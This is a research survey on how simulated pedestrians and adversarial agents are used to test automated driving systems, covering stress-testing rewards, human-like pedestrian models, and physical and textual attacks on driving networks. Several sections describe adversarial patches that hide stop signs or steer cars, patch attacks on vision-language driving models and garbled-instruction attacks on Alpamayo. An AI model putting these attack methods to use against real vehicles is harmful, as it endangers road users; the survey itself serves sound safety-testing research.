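Anyone who tests a car in a simulator has to decide what the simulated pedestrians want, what they can see and how quickly they can move. These choices can greatly change the result. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) put two kinds of pedestrian into the same CARLA traffic. Vehicles hit one kind in 23.3% of crossings and the other in 7.5%.

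Researchers mostly choose among four designs. A pedestrian can follow a path, try to be hit, search for the most probable way to make the car fail, or imitate how people perceive traffic and decide when to cross. Sequential Chicken, with its fitted crash penalties, is a simple version of the last design.

### Pedestrians that follow a path

CARLA's built-in walker receives a destination and a maximum speed, and the simulator moves it along a path with simple avoidance of anything that comes near. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the walker makes no decision about crossing and does not predict how vehicles will move. It can therefore step in front of a car without comparing the time it needs to cross with the time the car will take to arrive.

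Scripted pedestrians can also hide a car's faults. *HABIT* (2026) is a set of CARLA tests whose pedestrians use 4,730 recorded human motions. InterFuser, a program that drives directly from sensor data, has no collisions on the CARLA Leaderboard, a standard benchmark, but 5.24 per kilometre on *HABIT*. The tests also measure how badly a collision would injure someone and how often the car brakes for no reason.

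### Pedestrians that try to be hit

Yuhang Yang's master's thesis, *Suicidal Pedestrian*, uses reinforcement learning to train a CARLA pedestrian that seeks collisions. It can start anywhere within a set distance of the car and move freely, so the encounters are more varied than scripted ones. The pedestrian exposed wrong decisions by two then state-of-the-art driving programs.

*Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling* (2023) also rewards the pedestrian for the force of the collision. For most of the approach, this pedestrian follows almost the same path as one trained with an earlier reward. In the last few steps, it turns and walks straight at the car to make the collision head-on. The turn is not much use to a tester, because by then the car has usually braked in time or failed to.

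A programmer can also write hostile behaviour by hand. Wang, Dogar and colleagues describe a jaywalker model by Muktadir and Whitehead that switches between states such as waiting, crossing and frozen. The simulated pedestrian can dash into the road, stop halfway or retreat. All these movements are physically possible, but the model isn't designed to produce them at the moments a real person would make them.

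### Searching for the most probable failure

Adaptive stress testing tries to find the most probable way for a system to fail. Researchers first used it on a system that prevents aircraft collisions. An adversary controls everything uncertain in the simulation, which at a crosswalk means the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensor readings. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give the adversary's reward at each step as

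R = 0, if a failure has happened

R = −α − β · f(s), if time has run out without a failure

R = −g(a) − η · h(s), at any other step.

Here s is the state and a is the adversary's action. The constant α is a large penalty for finding no failure. The term f(s) is usually the final distance between pedestrian and car, so the adversary can learn to get close before it has caused a collision. The term h(s) is an optional hint during the run, and β and η set the weights of these two terms.

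The penalty for improbable motion, g(a), grows as the action a becomes less likely. If g(a) is −log P(a), where P(a) is the action's probability, the penalties for a whole run add up to −log of the run's probability, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If we ignore the hints, the adversary then gets the best reward from the most probable run that ends in failure. Many less probable failures may still add up to a greater risk.

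Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a crosswalk. They used a substitute for −log P(a):

g(a) = log(1 + M)

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an action is from the expected one, relative to how much such actions normally vary. They expect a pedestrian to keep walking at the same velocity, and they expect the sensors to make no errors. Accelerations to the side have a variance of 0.01, and accelerations in the walking direction and sensor errors have a variance of 0.1. For one pedestrian,

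M = √(side² / 0.01 + forward² / 0.1 + sum of squared sensor errors / 0.1).

Suppose the pedestrian accelerates sideways, towards the car, at 0.3 metres per second squared in one step. Then M = √(0.09 / 0.01) = 3, and the reward for the step is −log 4 = −1.39. The same acceleration straight ahead is less unusual, with M = 0.95 and a reward of −0.67. If the sideways acceleration comes with a half-metre error in the pedestrian's measured position, M rises to √(9 + 2.5) = 3.39, and the reward is −1.48.

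These penalties are small compared with the penalty for not finding a collision. With α = 10,000 and β = 1,000, a run that ends with the pedestrian two metres from the car receives a reward of −12,000. A hundred sideways steps like the one above would reduce the reward by only 139. The adversary will therefore choose very strange behaviour if nothing more ordinary leads to a collision.

The car in the experiment had a target speed of 25 miles per hour (about 40 km/h). It followed a formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, which the researchers had changed to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. The researchers compared two ways of training the adversary: a tree search through possible sequences of actions and a neural network.

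| Starting position | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: total penalty | Neural network: simulator steps | Neural network: total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the centre of the near lane | 491 million | 131 | 800,000 | 62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from it | 1.85 million | 38 | 800,000 | 1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 161 | 1 million | 52 |

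The neural network found a more probable collision in all three cases, and in two of them it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps. Its most informative result is the collision with a penalty of 1.7. The pedestrian did almost nothing unusual and just kept walking, but the car detected them too late. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues blame the car for this collision and the pedestrians for the other two.

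The substitute penalty also changes which failure counts as most likely. Suppose one sequence has a violent swerve with M = 4 followed by three ordinary steps, and another has four slight movements with M = 1 each. The penalty is log 5 = 1.61 for the first and 4 × log 2 = 2.77 for the second, so the adversary prefers the swerve. But under the paper's pedestrian model, a normal distribution, the four slight movements are about 400 times as probable. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses M itself as the penalty. Both sequences then have a penalty of 4, which reduces the distortion but does not remove it, because the more probable sequence should have the lower penalty.

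Koren and Kochenderfer also trained one adversary on a range of starting positions and speeds. They divided the range into 32 regions, and the adversary found a collision in every one. The older methods had searched from the center of each region, but the most probable collision started elsewhere, so a test with a few fixed starting conditions can miss the most likely failure.

### Which collisions are the car's fault?

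Kuutti and colleagues, who trained the adversarial lead car described earlier, object that the pedestrian would be to blame for most of the collisions that adaptive stress testing found. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues had already acknowledged this problem. They counted any collision as a failure, but suggested counting only those for which the car was responsible.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, made this change using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for assigning blame. The rules define a safe distance and say how each road user must respond once the distance is too short. For a car approaching someone who is not moving along the road, and with no reaction delay, the safe distance is

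d = v² / (2b),

where v is the car's speed and b is how hard it must brake. At 11.1 metres per second and with the paper's value of 6.86 metres per second squared for b, d is about 9 metres. A response time of one second would increase it to about 22 metres. The choice of such values therefore helps decide who gets the blame.

With the new reward, a collision counts as a failure only if the car responded improperly for more than a set share of the run. Corso, Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 runs with each reward. The car had usually done nothing wrong in the collisions under the original reward, but under the new one it had responded improperly in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run.

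In one of these collisions, the car does not stop for a pedestrian who walks out in front of it. The car is clearly at fault, but it fails to stop because the adversary has added errors to the car's sensor readings. No pedestrian can do that, so the collision is better evidence about sensor faults than about dangerous pedestrians. For this reason, Kuutti and colleagues did not alter their victims' observations.

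The search also kept finding the same failure, so Corso, Du and colleagues tried a second reward, which favours failures that differ from those already found. They tested it with two cars and two pedestrians and counted any approach within half a metre as a failure. Under the original reward, all 25 failures involved a pedestrian who came too close to a stopped car. Under the new one, the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian in 4 of the 25, and the second car followed the first too closely in 6. Pedestrians still caused the other 15. They left combining the two changes to future work.

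Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022), in *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification*, also included the responsibility rules in the reward for a search set at a pedestrian crossing. Other researchers avoid assigning blame by making sure the car can avoid a crash. *Generating Useful Accident Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2022) first finds traffic that makes a planner crash and then looks for a path that would have avoided it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) generates only tests in which safe driving is possible, so any incident is the autopilot's failure.

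None of these changes makes the pedestrian more realistic. In adaptive stress testing, the expected pedestrian keeps walking whatever the car does, so walking in front of an approaching car can be the most probable behaviour in the simulation, even though a real pedestrian would usually look first.

### A pedestrian with human limits

Wang, Dogar and colleagues used a pedestrian model called COMMOTIONS, which combines noisy perception, limits on movement and a process for deciding when to cross. Its settings can represent pedestrians who see, decide and walk differently, and the same simulated pedestrian can behave differently from one run to the next. An earlier study found that the model matched the outcomes of encounters between people in linked driving and walking simulators.

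The researchers first compared this human-like pedestrian with CARLA's walker. They tested each with CARLA's own simple vehicle controller and with Autoware, an open-source driving stack with its own perception and planning. A car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h, with no other traffic. The pedestrian appeared two metres from the kerb when the car's time to arrival (TTA) at the crossing point was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds. Each condition had 20 runs, which for the human-like pedestrian consisted of four runs with each of five individuals.

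Neither controller hit the human-like pedestrian, but CARLA's walker had several collisions, mostly at 10 and 14 seconds. The human-like pedestrian crossed first in about 10% of runs at 6 seconds and in nearly all runs at 18 seconds. Studies of real pedestrians also find that people cross more readily when they have more time. CARLA's walker showed no clear trend. With CARLA's controller, it often crossed first even at 6 seconds, when the car had to brake harder than 2.5 metres per second squared in more than 80% of runs. With the human-like pedestrian, the car braked that hard in fewer than 20% of runs in every condition.

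There is good evidence that the human-like pedestrian behaves more realistically, but the collision results are harder to interpret. A true collision rate of 5% would produce no collisions in 20 runs about a third of the time. CARLA can place its walker only at preset points, so the two pedestrians did not always start from the same spot, which could explain some of the difference. CARLA's controller does not actively yield, so if the car hit nobody, that was probably because the pedestrians waited. A low collision rate with careful pedestrians therefore does not show that the car is careful.

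### The search for near misses

In the second experiment, the researchers looked for dangerous encounters that ordinary human variation could produce. They measured danger by post-encroachment time (PET), the seconds between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. For each of 100 simulated individuals, they searched for the TTA between 6 and 18 seconds that gave the lowest PET. They ran 60 simulations per individual against CARLA's controller, and after the first 15 they used the results so far to choose each new TTA.

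Eight of the 100 individuals had a PET below 1.5 seconds, mostly when the car was 6 to 10 seconds away. None of the eight had such a near miss in every run, even at those arrival times. Each individual's figure is the worst of 60 partly random runs, so the result does not mean that 8% of encounters are dangerous.

The researchers then tuned the car's braking distance, which is how far away it begins an emergency stop. They searched values from 4 to 25 metres for the one that lost the least time, provided that no encounter in the tuning set had a PET below 1.5 seconds or braking harder than the comfort limit of 2.5 metres per second squared. They tuned it separately on three sets of equal size: the near misses, random encounters with human-like pedestrians, and encounters with the scripted jaywalker. The paper does not give the chosen distances in metres, but it reports that the one tuned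 on the jaywalker was much larger. A car braking from 30 km/h at the comfort limit needs about 14 metres to stop.

The table shows how each version of the car then performed with the 100 human-like pedestrians, with each pedestrian arriving at the time that had produced their lowest PET.

| Encounters used for tuning | Mean PET | Lowest PET | Runs with sudden braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
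| None (default setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Near misses | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like encounters | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Scripted jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning on near misses eliminated every encounter with a post-encroachment time (PET) below 1.5 seconds and made the ride smoother and faster. Tuning on random encounters did about as well on average but left at least one near miss. Tuning on the jaywalker made the car safe enough by this measure, but the car braked suddenly more than twice as often as the one tuned on near misses and lost five times as much time.

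Wang, Dogar and colleagues conclude that exaggerated pedestrians make a car overcautious. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the human-like pedestrians. The final test used the same pedestrian model as two of the tuning sets, and it included the same near misses used to tune one version of the car. No version faced the jaywalker in the final test, and one that starts braking late might do badly if someone dashed into the road. The extra caution also added only 0.2 seconds per encounter. The delay could be much larger on a crowded street, but the experiment had only one pedestrian at a time.

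### Ten behaviours from one set of limits

The pedestrian in the September 2026 study by Wang, Ebel and colleagues can also cross several lanes of traffic and change its decision partway. Reinforcement learning produced its behaviour from a set of human limits and a reward, without programmed rules for when to wait or retreat.

The simulated pedestrian is limited in what it sees and how it moves. It sees at most the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, within 70 metres, and judges their distance with random errors. It uses these distances to estimate each vehicle's speed and acceleration. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, and a change of movement begins after an average delay of 0.35 seconds. It walks at 1.2 metres per second and runs at 3.

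There is good reason to give simulated pedestrians imperfect perception. Wang's thesis, *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), shows that noisy vision can explain how people's crossing decisions depend on a vehicle's speed and time to arrival. Some studies have found that, for the same time to arrival, people are more willing to cross in front of a faster vehicle. The faster vehicle is farther away, so it can look safer than it is. A simulated pedestrian with perfect knowledge would not make this mistake, so a test that used one could miss accidents caused by it.

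Wang, Ebel and colleagues checked the model against ten behaviours from earlier studies of real pedestrians:

- Before crossing, people hesitate, and after a long wait they accept shorter gaps.
- They accept a gap more often when the vehicle will take longer to arrive or, for the same arrival time, is moving faster.
- When a vehicle is giving way, they start sooner if it approaches slowly or stops farther from the crossing.
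- Once in the road, they sometimes give up and return to the kerb, and in danger they run or step back.
- They cross all lanes at once in light traffic, but in heavy traffic they go lane by lane.

The model generally changed its behaviour in the same direction as people do. For example, the odds that it hesitated rose nearly twelvefold with each step from light to medium to heavy traffic. The odds that it ran rose by only about 10% per step, which could be due to chance. Most of the comparisons cover only the direction of an effect, so the model could still hesitate or run far more often than people do.

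In 10,000 trials, the model reached the other side in 82.3%, never crossed in 10.2% and was hit in 7.5%. CARLA's walker was hit in 23.3% of 2,000 trials. The model's collision rate was 9.5% on a map it had not trained on, and further training there lowered the rate to 8.2%.

A collision rate of 7.5% is much better than the walker's but still far too high for a person. Someone crossing four roads a day would be hit about twice a week. In training, the simulated vehicles did not give way to pedestrians, which makes crossing harder than on many streets. The reward may be another cause. The pedestrian earns 45 points in total for crossing safely, loses 120 for being hit, and loses 0.2 for each second that passes. A collision is therefore as bad as ten minutes of delay, which is much more than the 3 seconds Soni and Fox estimated but still little for a serious injury. If the only alternative were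 never to cross, and we ignore the smaller reward terms, this pedestrian should accept any collision risk below 27%, the point at which the expected gain (45 × 0.73) about equals the expected loss (120 × 0.27).

Simulated pedestrians can also learn from real near misses. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* first trains the pedestrian and the vehicle on 336 recorded encounters, then continues their training in CARLA. The paper reports that its judges could not tell the resulting evasive movements from real ones. But these pedestrians have learned to avoid collisions, so they too may prevent accidents that the car would have caused.

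### Ordinary accidents and deliberate attacks

To find faults that will matter on the road, a tester needs simulated pedestrians who make the same mistakes as real people, about as often. A human-like model suits this purpose better than one designed to get hit. The model should also represent people who differ from the average, because eight of the 100 individuals in the near-miss search produced all the dangerous encounters, and a model of the average pedestrian might have produced none.

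Exaggerated pedestrians are also more realistic than they first appear. The scripted jaywalker's dash and retreat resemble the running and stepping back on the list of documented behaviours. The jaywalker is unrealistic mainly in when and how often it does these things. A child or a drunk person might do them when most adults would not, and COMMOTIONS leaves out influences such as groups and cultural norms. A car that fails only against the jaywalker may therefore have a fault that matters, but nobody can judge how much without knowing how often people behave like that. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty* (2026) proposes representing such differences by giving each pedestrian a hidden tendency to jaywalk.

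A malicious pedestrian need not resemble the average person. Someone who wants to stop a car may walk in front of it every time, even if almost nobody else would. Adaptive stress testing penalizes this behaviour for being improbable, which makes sense for accidents but not for attacks. But human attackers still misjudge distances, need time to react and cannot run at 10 metres per second for long, and most of them want to survive. A simulated pedestrian that only seeks collisions lacks this wish to survive, whereas rewards that keep adversarial cars natural, such as Wachi's, include something similar.

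The choice of pedestrian should therefore depend on the claim that the test is meant to support:

| Claim about the car | Suitable pedestrian | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| It detects and responds to people in simple situations | CARLA's walker | Collisions may be the walker's fault, and regular movement may hide the car's faults |
| It is safe among ordinary pedestrians | Human-like, with many different individuals | The pedestrians may prevent the collisions |
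| Its most likely failure at a crossing is a particular one | Adaptive stress testing with a realistic pedestrian model and a rule for blame | "Most likely" is only as accurate as the pedestrian model |
| It avoids every collision that it could avoid | Collision-seeking, with human speed limits and a check that the car had a way out | Finding no failure is weak evidence |
| A hostile person cannot easily stop it or make it crash | Human limits combined with an attacker's aims | The result depends on how much risk the attacker accepts |

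None of these studies tests the last kind of pedestrian. The model by Wang, Ebel and colleagues would be a good starting point, because its limits are separate from its reward. A researcher could keep its noisy vision, delayed movements and penalty for being hit, and add a reward for every second that the car stands still. The simulated pedestrian might then behave like the people who stepped in front of the minibuses in La Rochelle and Trikala for fun. The researcher could repeat the training with smaller penalties for being hit to see how much danger an attacker has to accept before they can do more than delay the car.

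## Does fooling one model defeat the whole vehicle?

The failures a simulated pedestrian can expose also depend on the driving software being tested, because the rest of the system may compensate for an error in one network. The best measurements of how often this happens come from a different kind of attack, which alters what a camera records, for example by putting a printed pattern on a stop sign.

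### Where an error can disappear

A camera network usually passes its detections to a tracker, which links detections from successive images into a record of each object, known as a track. Trackers tolerate gaps, so the tracker can keep a pedestrian's track even if the network misses the pedestrian in one image. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of several trackers. The one in Baidu's Apollo driving stack creates a track after four detections in a row and deletes it only after six misses in a row, or 0.3 seconds at 20 images a second. A tracker from a research paper tolerates 40 misses, or two seconds.

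Other parts of the vehicle can also make up for the missed detection. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, may register the pedestrian when the camera does not. The planner may already be slowing the car for a junction. The controller, which turns the planned path into steering, throttle and braking, can smooth out a sudden change in the plan. Fixed rules can also override the networks.

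The same parts can pass errors on or add their own. A planner cannot avoid a pedestrian who is missing from its input, and a tracker that waits for four detections reacts more slowly to someone who has just appeared.

### Why multiplying the probabilities misleads

In a hypothetical example, an attack makes the camera network miss a pedestrian in 60% of images. The tracker drops the pedestrian after six misses in a row, so the attack succeeds if the network misses all six images just before the car's last chance to brake. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%.

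But successive images are nearly identical, so a network that misses the pedestrian in one will probably miss them in the next. Suppose the network still misses 60% of images overall, but after one miss it misses the next image 90% of the time. The probability of six misses in a row is 0.6 × 0.9⁵, or 35%. In the extreme case, the light or the viewing angle determines the result for the whole approach, and the network misses either every image or none. The attack then succeeds 60% of the time, although the error rate per image is still 60%.

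Multiplying failure rates across the parts of the stack causes the same problem. Suppose lidar misses the pedestrian on 5% of approaches and an emergency-braking rule fails on 10%. Multiplying these by the camera's 4.7% gives a collision on about one approach in 4,300. But a pedestrian who is mostly behind a parked van may be hard for every sensor to detect, and the braking rule depends on those sensors. If the camera misses all six images on 60% of approaches, and every lidar miss falls on an approach where the camera and the rule also fail, the car hits the pedestrian on one approach in 20. The probability that every part fails can be as high as the smallest of the separate probabilities, but no higher.

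Some evidence suggests that real errors come in runs. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed printed patterns on simulated bus shelters and billboards in CARLA. They tested three vision-language models, which interpret camera images and recommend a driving action in words. The models recommended the unsafe action in about 75% of images, compared with 4% to 6% without the patterns. If the errors were independent, an average run would last about four images. The actual runs averaged 6.2 to 7.8 images, with half a second between images.

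### Stop signs that the car still obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether three earlier attacks that hide stop signs would make a car drive past one. They printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them from 45 metres to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detection networks found the sign at each distance. In a simulator, they removed some of the car's stop-sign detections to match the measured rates, then fed the remaining detections to a tracker, Apollo's planner and a standard controller. The car approached at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each setting.

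The attacks made the networks miss the stop sign in 5% to 71% of images on average, but the car never ran a stop sign that it would otherwise have obeyed. The attacks worked mainly at long range. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and one of the attacked networks still detected the sign in 90% of images from 15 to 20 metres away.

The 71% figure is also less impressive than it looks. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and in five of them the network could not detect an ordinary stop sign either. By the same calculation, a sign with no pattern on it would score 66%.

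Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which a missed sign affects braking. Across the six combinations of attack and speed they compared, the car ran the sign in about 70% of trials on average, up from none. An attack's average success against a network is a poor guide to its effect on the car. For one network, the average miss rate rose only from 41% to 62%, but violations at 35 miles per hour rose from 0% to 100%.

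The original result of no violations also depends on the car's brakes. In a further test of one earlier attack at 35 miles per hour, a car that could brake at 6 metres per second squared always stopped in time. When it could brake at only 3.4, it ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. With the weaker brakes, the car needed about 36 metres to stop instead of 20, so it had to react at a distance where the attack hid the sign almost completely.

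The simulation removed each detection independently, which probably made long runs of misses rarer than they are in reality. At the distance where the network found the sign in 90% of images, the violation rate could have been as high as 10% if all the misses had occurred together.

Pedestrians were easier to hide than stop signs. Collisions occurred in 47% of runs on average with an earlier attack that used patterned T-shirts, and in 82% with the redesigned version. Wang, Luo and colleagues do not report a collision rate for pedestrians in ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the patterns caused.

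### Signs that commercial cars remember

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried the same three attacks on the sign-recognition systems of four commercial cars, all 2023 or 2024 models. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patterns using two publicly available networks. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, three times each. Two combinations hid the sign every time, and the other 28 never did. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which still recognized altered speed-limit signs. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar networks.

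One possible reason is that many cars remember signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car could recognize it. To make the car believe in a false sign, the attack needs to work only once. If the approach has m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability f, then

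P(hidden sign) = fᵐ

P(false sign) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

With f = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding a sign works 3% of the time and creating a false one works 97%. Memory therefore protects the car against hidden signs but makes it more vulnerable to false ones.

When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied this reasoning to measurements of the three hiding attacks, the estimated success rates fell from 87% to 45%, from 57% to 7% and from 48% to 5%. These estimates may be too low because they treat the probabilities being multiplied as independent. The success rates of the two weaker attacks are probably still low, because at some distances they hid the sign in only 10% and 3% of images, respectively.

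Memory cannot fully explain the cars' resistance. The only car that the attacks fooled has a memory for signs, while the one car without such a memory resisted every attack. The cars' networks may differ too much from those used to design the patterns. The slow speed of the tests may also have helped. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than four seconds at 30 mph, so it has far fewer chances to recognize the sign at the higher speed.

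An earlier test on a commercial car had more success. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) drove a car past printed speed-limit signs on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car's sign reader, and did so on almost every lap. Some made the car read a different speed limit, and others froze the system for about a minute. But the researchers had screened about 1,500 designs and printed only the most promising, so 40% is not the success rate of a typical design. They also counted an attack as a failure when the car did not react to the sign, even though a hiding attack aims for that result.

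Both studies recorded what the sign-recognition system reported, not how the car drove. They show that attacks can fool commercial products, sometimes very reliably, but not that the cars would then have run a stop sign or broken the speed limit.

### Stopping a car and steering it

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, examined whether errors in the image network changed how the car drove. They attacked three driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing their code. The attacker knew the details of each program's image network but not of its other parts, and could only place a printed pattern in the scene. The researchers tested one straight road and one turn in a simulated town, where all three programs normally drove without mistakes.

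Patterns designed to stop the car worked against all three programs. A pattern of random noise did not stop TCP, so not every strange object on the road has this effect. Each program had its own pattern, so the result shows that this kind of attack works on different programs, but not that a single pattern would work on more than one.

Patterns designed to steer the car changed the direction that the image networks of TCP and NEAT predicted, but at first they barely changed the steering. Both programs have a rule that compares the predicted direction with the next GPS point on the route and steers towards that point if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched off TCP's rule, the attack made the car leave its lane. NEAT stayed on course even without the rule, probably because of its controller. TCP's rule alone makes a steering attack impossible in at least 30% of locations in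 the town.

The difference between stopping and steering makes sense because a route specifies the car's direction, which lets a rule detect a wrong turn. The route doesn't show whether something is blocking the road, and a designer would hesitate to let a rule override the brakes, because a needless stop is usually less dangerous than a missed one.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) found a pattern similar to that of Wong and colleagues in cars that share sensor data. In CARLA, false data made a car brake for no reason on 9 of 12 roads, but delayed necessary braking in only 4 of 10 cases. These samples are small.

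Rules that resist one attack may not resist a more flexible one. In *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the car, watches how the victim responds, and changes the picture to correct the victim's course. In CARLA, this diverted the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. The method also had a high success rate against TCP. The patterns that failed to steer TCP were fixed in place, so they could not be adjusted as the car responded.

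### Driving models with fewer separate parts

Many newer systems are end-to-end models, in which one trained network turns sensor data into a planned path, leaving fewer places where a separate module could catch an error. Vision-language-action models also take instructions in words, and some generate written reasoning before the planned path.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, disturbed only the camera images of two end-to-end programs, TransFuser and InterFuser. They scored driving from 0 to 100, combining the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Blurring every image reduced TransFuser's score from 100 to 0.1 and InterFuser's from 74 to 1.5, even though both programs still had working lidar. Blurring one image in 11 reduced TransFuser's score to 36, although a tracker like Apollo's would ignore a single missed image.

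InterFuser, which has a separate safety controller, scored 70 with the same occasional blurring. Sahu and colleagues credit the controller for InterFuser's smaller losses overall, but the controller also made InterFuser so cautious that it ran out of time on the undisturbed route. Only the largest effects are convincing, because the scores come from a single 1.1-kilometre route and vary a lot. In several tests with other kinds of interference, for example, InterFuser scored 100, better than with no interference.

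Even with an end-to-end model, a successful attack doesn't necessarily cause a crash. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) garbled the spelling and capitalization of text instructions to NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models. In simulations where the car's actions affected what happened next, this pushed the car measurably off its path in up to 72% of runs. Collisions also increased, but the 72% figure is for deviations, many of which may have been harmless. The models' written reasoning was also a poor guide to their driving, since either the reasoning or the path could change while the other stayed the same. Cleaning up the text with a simple set of rules greatly reduced the attack's effect, so a separate module can still help an end-to-end model.

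*Off the Rails* (2026) shows that a success rate can be misleading. On one recorded drive, its printed pattern succeeded against all four end-to-end planners tested. A random pattern also had a 100% success rate against one of them, although that planner's collision rate did not change.

Another weakness of tests on recorded drives is that the planner's mistakes do not affect what it sees next. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared these tests with closed-loop tests, where mistakes do affect what the planner sees. Training on one set of adversarial scenes gave a planner called DiffusionDrive its lowest collision rate on recorded drives. But in the closed-loop test, it collided in 38.8% of runs, slightly more than the 37.5% before the extra training.

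### When the adversary only moves

Most of these attacks cause the car to misperceive its surroundings. An adversarial pedestrian who steps off the kerb really is there, so the camera and lidar should agree, and the tracker has no error to remove. The parts of the stack that protect the car against altered images therefore do little against an adversary that only moves. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) reports that hostile traffic sharply reduced the scores and completion rates of several end-to-end models through physically plausible movement alone.

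An accurate view of the pedestrian also helps the car, because it can brake for someone it has detected. To cause a collision, the adversary has to exploit a bad prediction, a bad plan or a lack of time. Tracking can add to the delay. A tracker that needs four detections at 20 images a second takes about 0.2 seconds to accept a new pedestrian, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time. A pedestrian who changes direction behind a parked van could also make the tracker's estimate of their position wrong without altering any sensor reading.

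Controllers and fixed rules can still block attacks that depend on one network's strange behaviour. The robot runner that fell over when it observed its opponent had no separate system to keep it upright. If a pedestrian's odd movements made a car's planning network choose a sharp turn, a route rule like TCP's might override that choice. An adversary trained against the planning network alone could learn tricks that don't work on a complete car.

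Training against the whole stack avoids this problem. The stop-sign attacks improved when their designers accounted for braking distances and tracking, but an adversarial agent can learn to account for them by trial and error. If it is rewarded only when the vehicle collides, as some of the adversarial cars described earlier were, it gains nothing from causing errors that the rest of the stack corrects. It can also respond to what the car does, as the attacker with the screen did.

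An adversary whose only goal is to delay the car does not need to cause an error, and better sensors or stricter safety rules would only make the car stop more reliably.

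## How well do driving simulators predict what happens on the road?

Researchers can't let an adversary hit real cars during training, so they run nearly all adversarial tests of whole driving systems in simulators. The results apply to real roads only if the simulator gets the relevant details right. Simulators differ greatly in what they leave out, and those fast enough for long training usually leave out the sensors.

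### Four kinds of simulator

*Towards a Review on Simulated ADAS AD Testing* (2023) found 181 simulators in the literature on driver assistance and automated driving. CARLA, AirSim and SUMO were the most popular.

Two-dimensional traffic simulators such as SUMO and highway-env can give the driving program every road user's true position. Highway-env has no pedestrians, while SUMO can add pedestrians whose movement follows built-in rules.

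CARLA simulates cameras, lidar and GPS, so it can test a whole driving stack. Its pedestrians react only as well as the tester's pedestrian model allows.

Replay simulators start from recorded traffic. Waymax, which Waymo released in 2023, and GPUDrive, released in 2024, load short scenes from Waymo's public collection of recorded drives. They represent road users as boxes on a map and produce no camera images. A pedestrian who follows the recording repeats what the real person did, even if the car now behaves differently, and may walk into a car that has stopped. If the pedestrian is to react to the car, the tester has to replace the recording with a model that controls the pedestrian.

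Learned world models are neural networks that generate what a car's sensors would record next. In February 2026, Waymo announced one based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces camera and lidar data and responds to the car's driving. People in the generated scenes can react to the car, but their behaviour is learned from training data rather than set by rules that a tester could inspect.

The time each test takes limits how long an adversary can train. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested a car's response to a crossing pedestrian. Each test took an average of 30 seconds in CARLA and 16 seconds in a simple simulator, including the time needed to choose the tests. The StarCraft adversaries of Peng and colleagues needed 2 million training episodes on one map, and 18 million with an older kind of reward. At 30 seconds each, 2 million episodes would take one machine almost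 two years. The 50,000 episodes that Kuutti and colleagues ran against each car-following network would take 17 days. GPUDrive can simulate more than a million steps a second by running many scenes at once on a graphics processor. It could run 2 million short scenes in minutes, although training the adversary's network would take longer.

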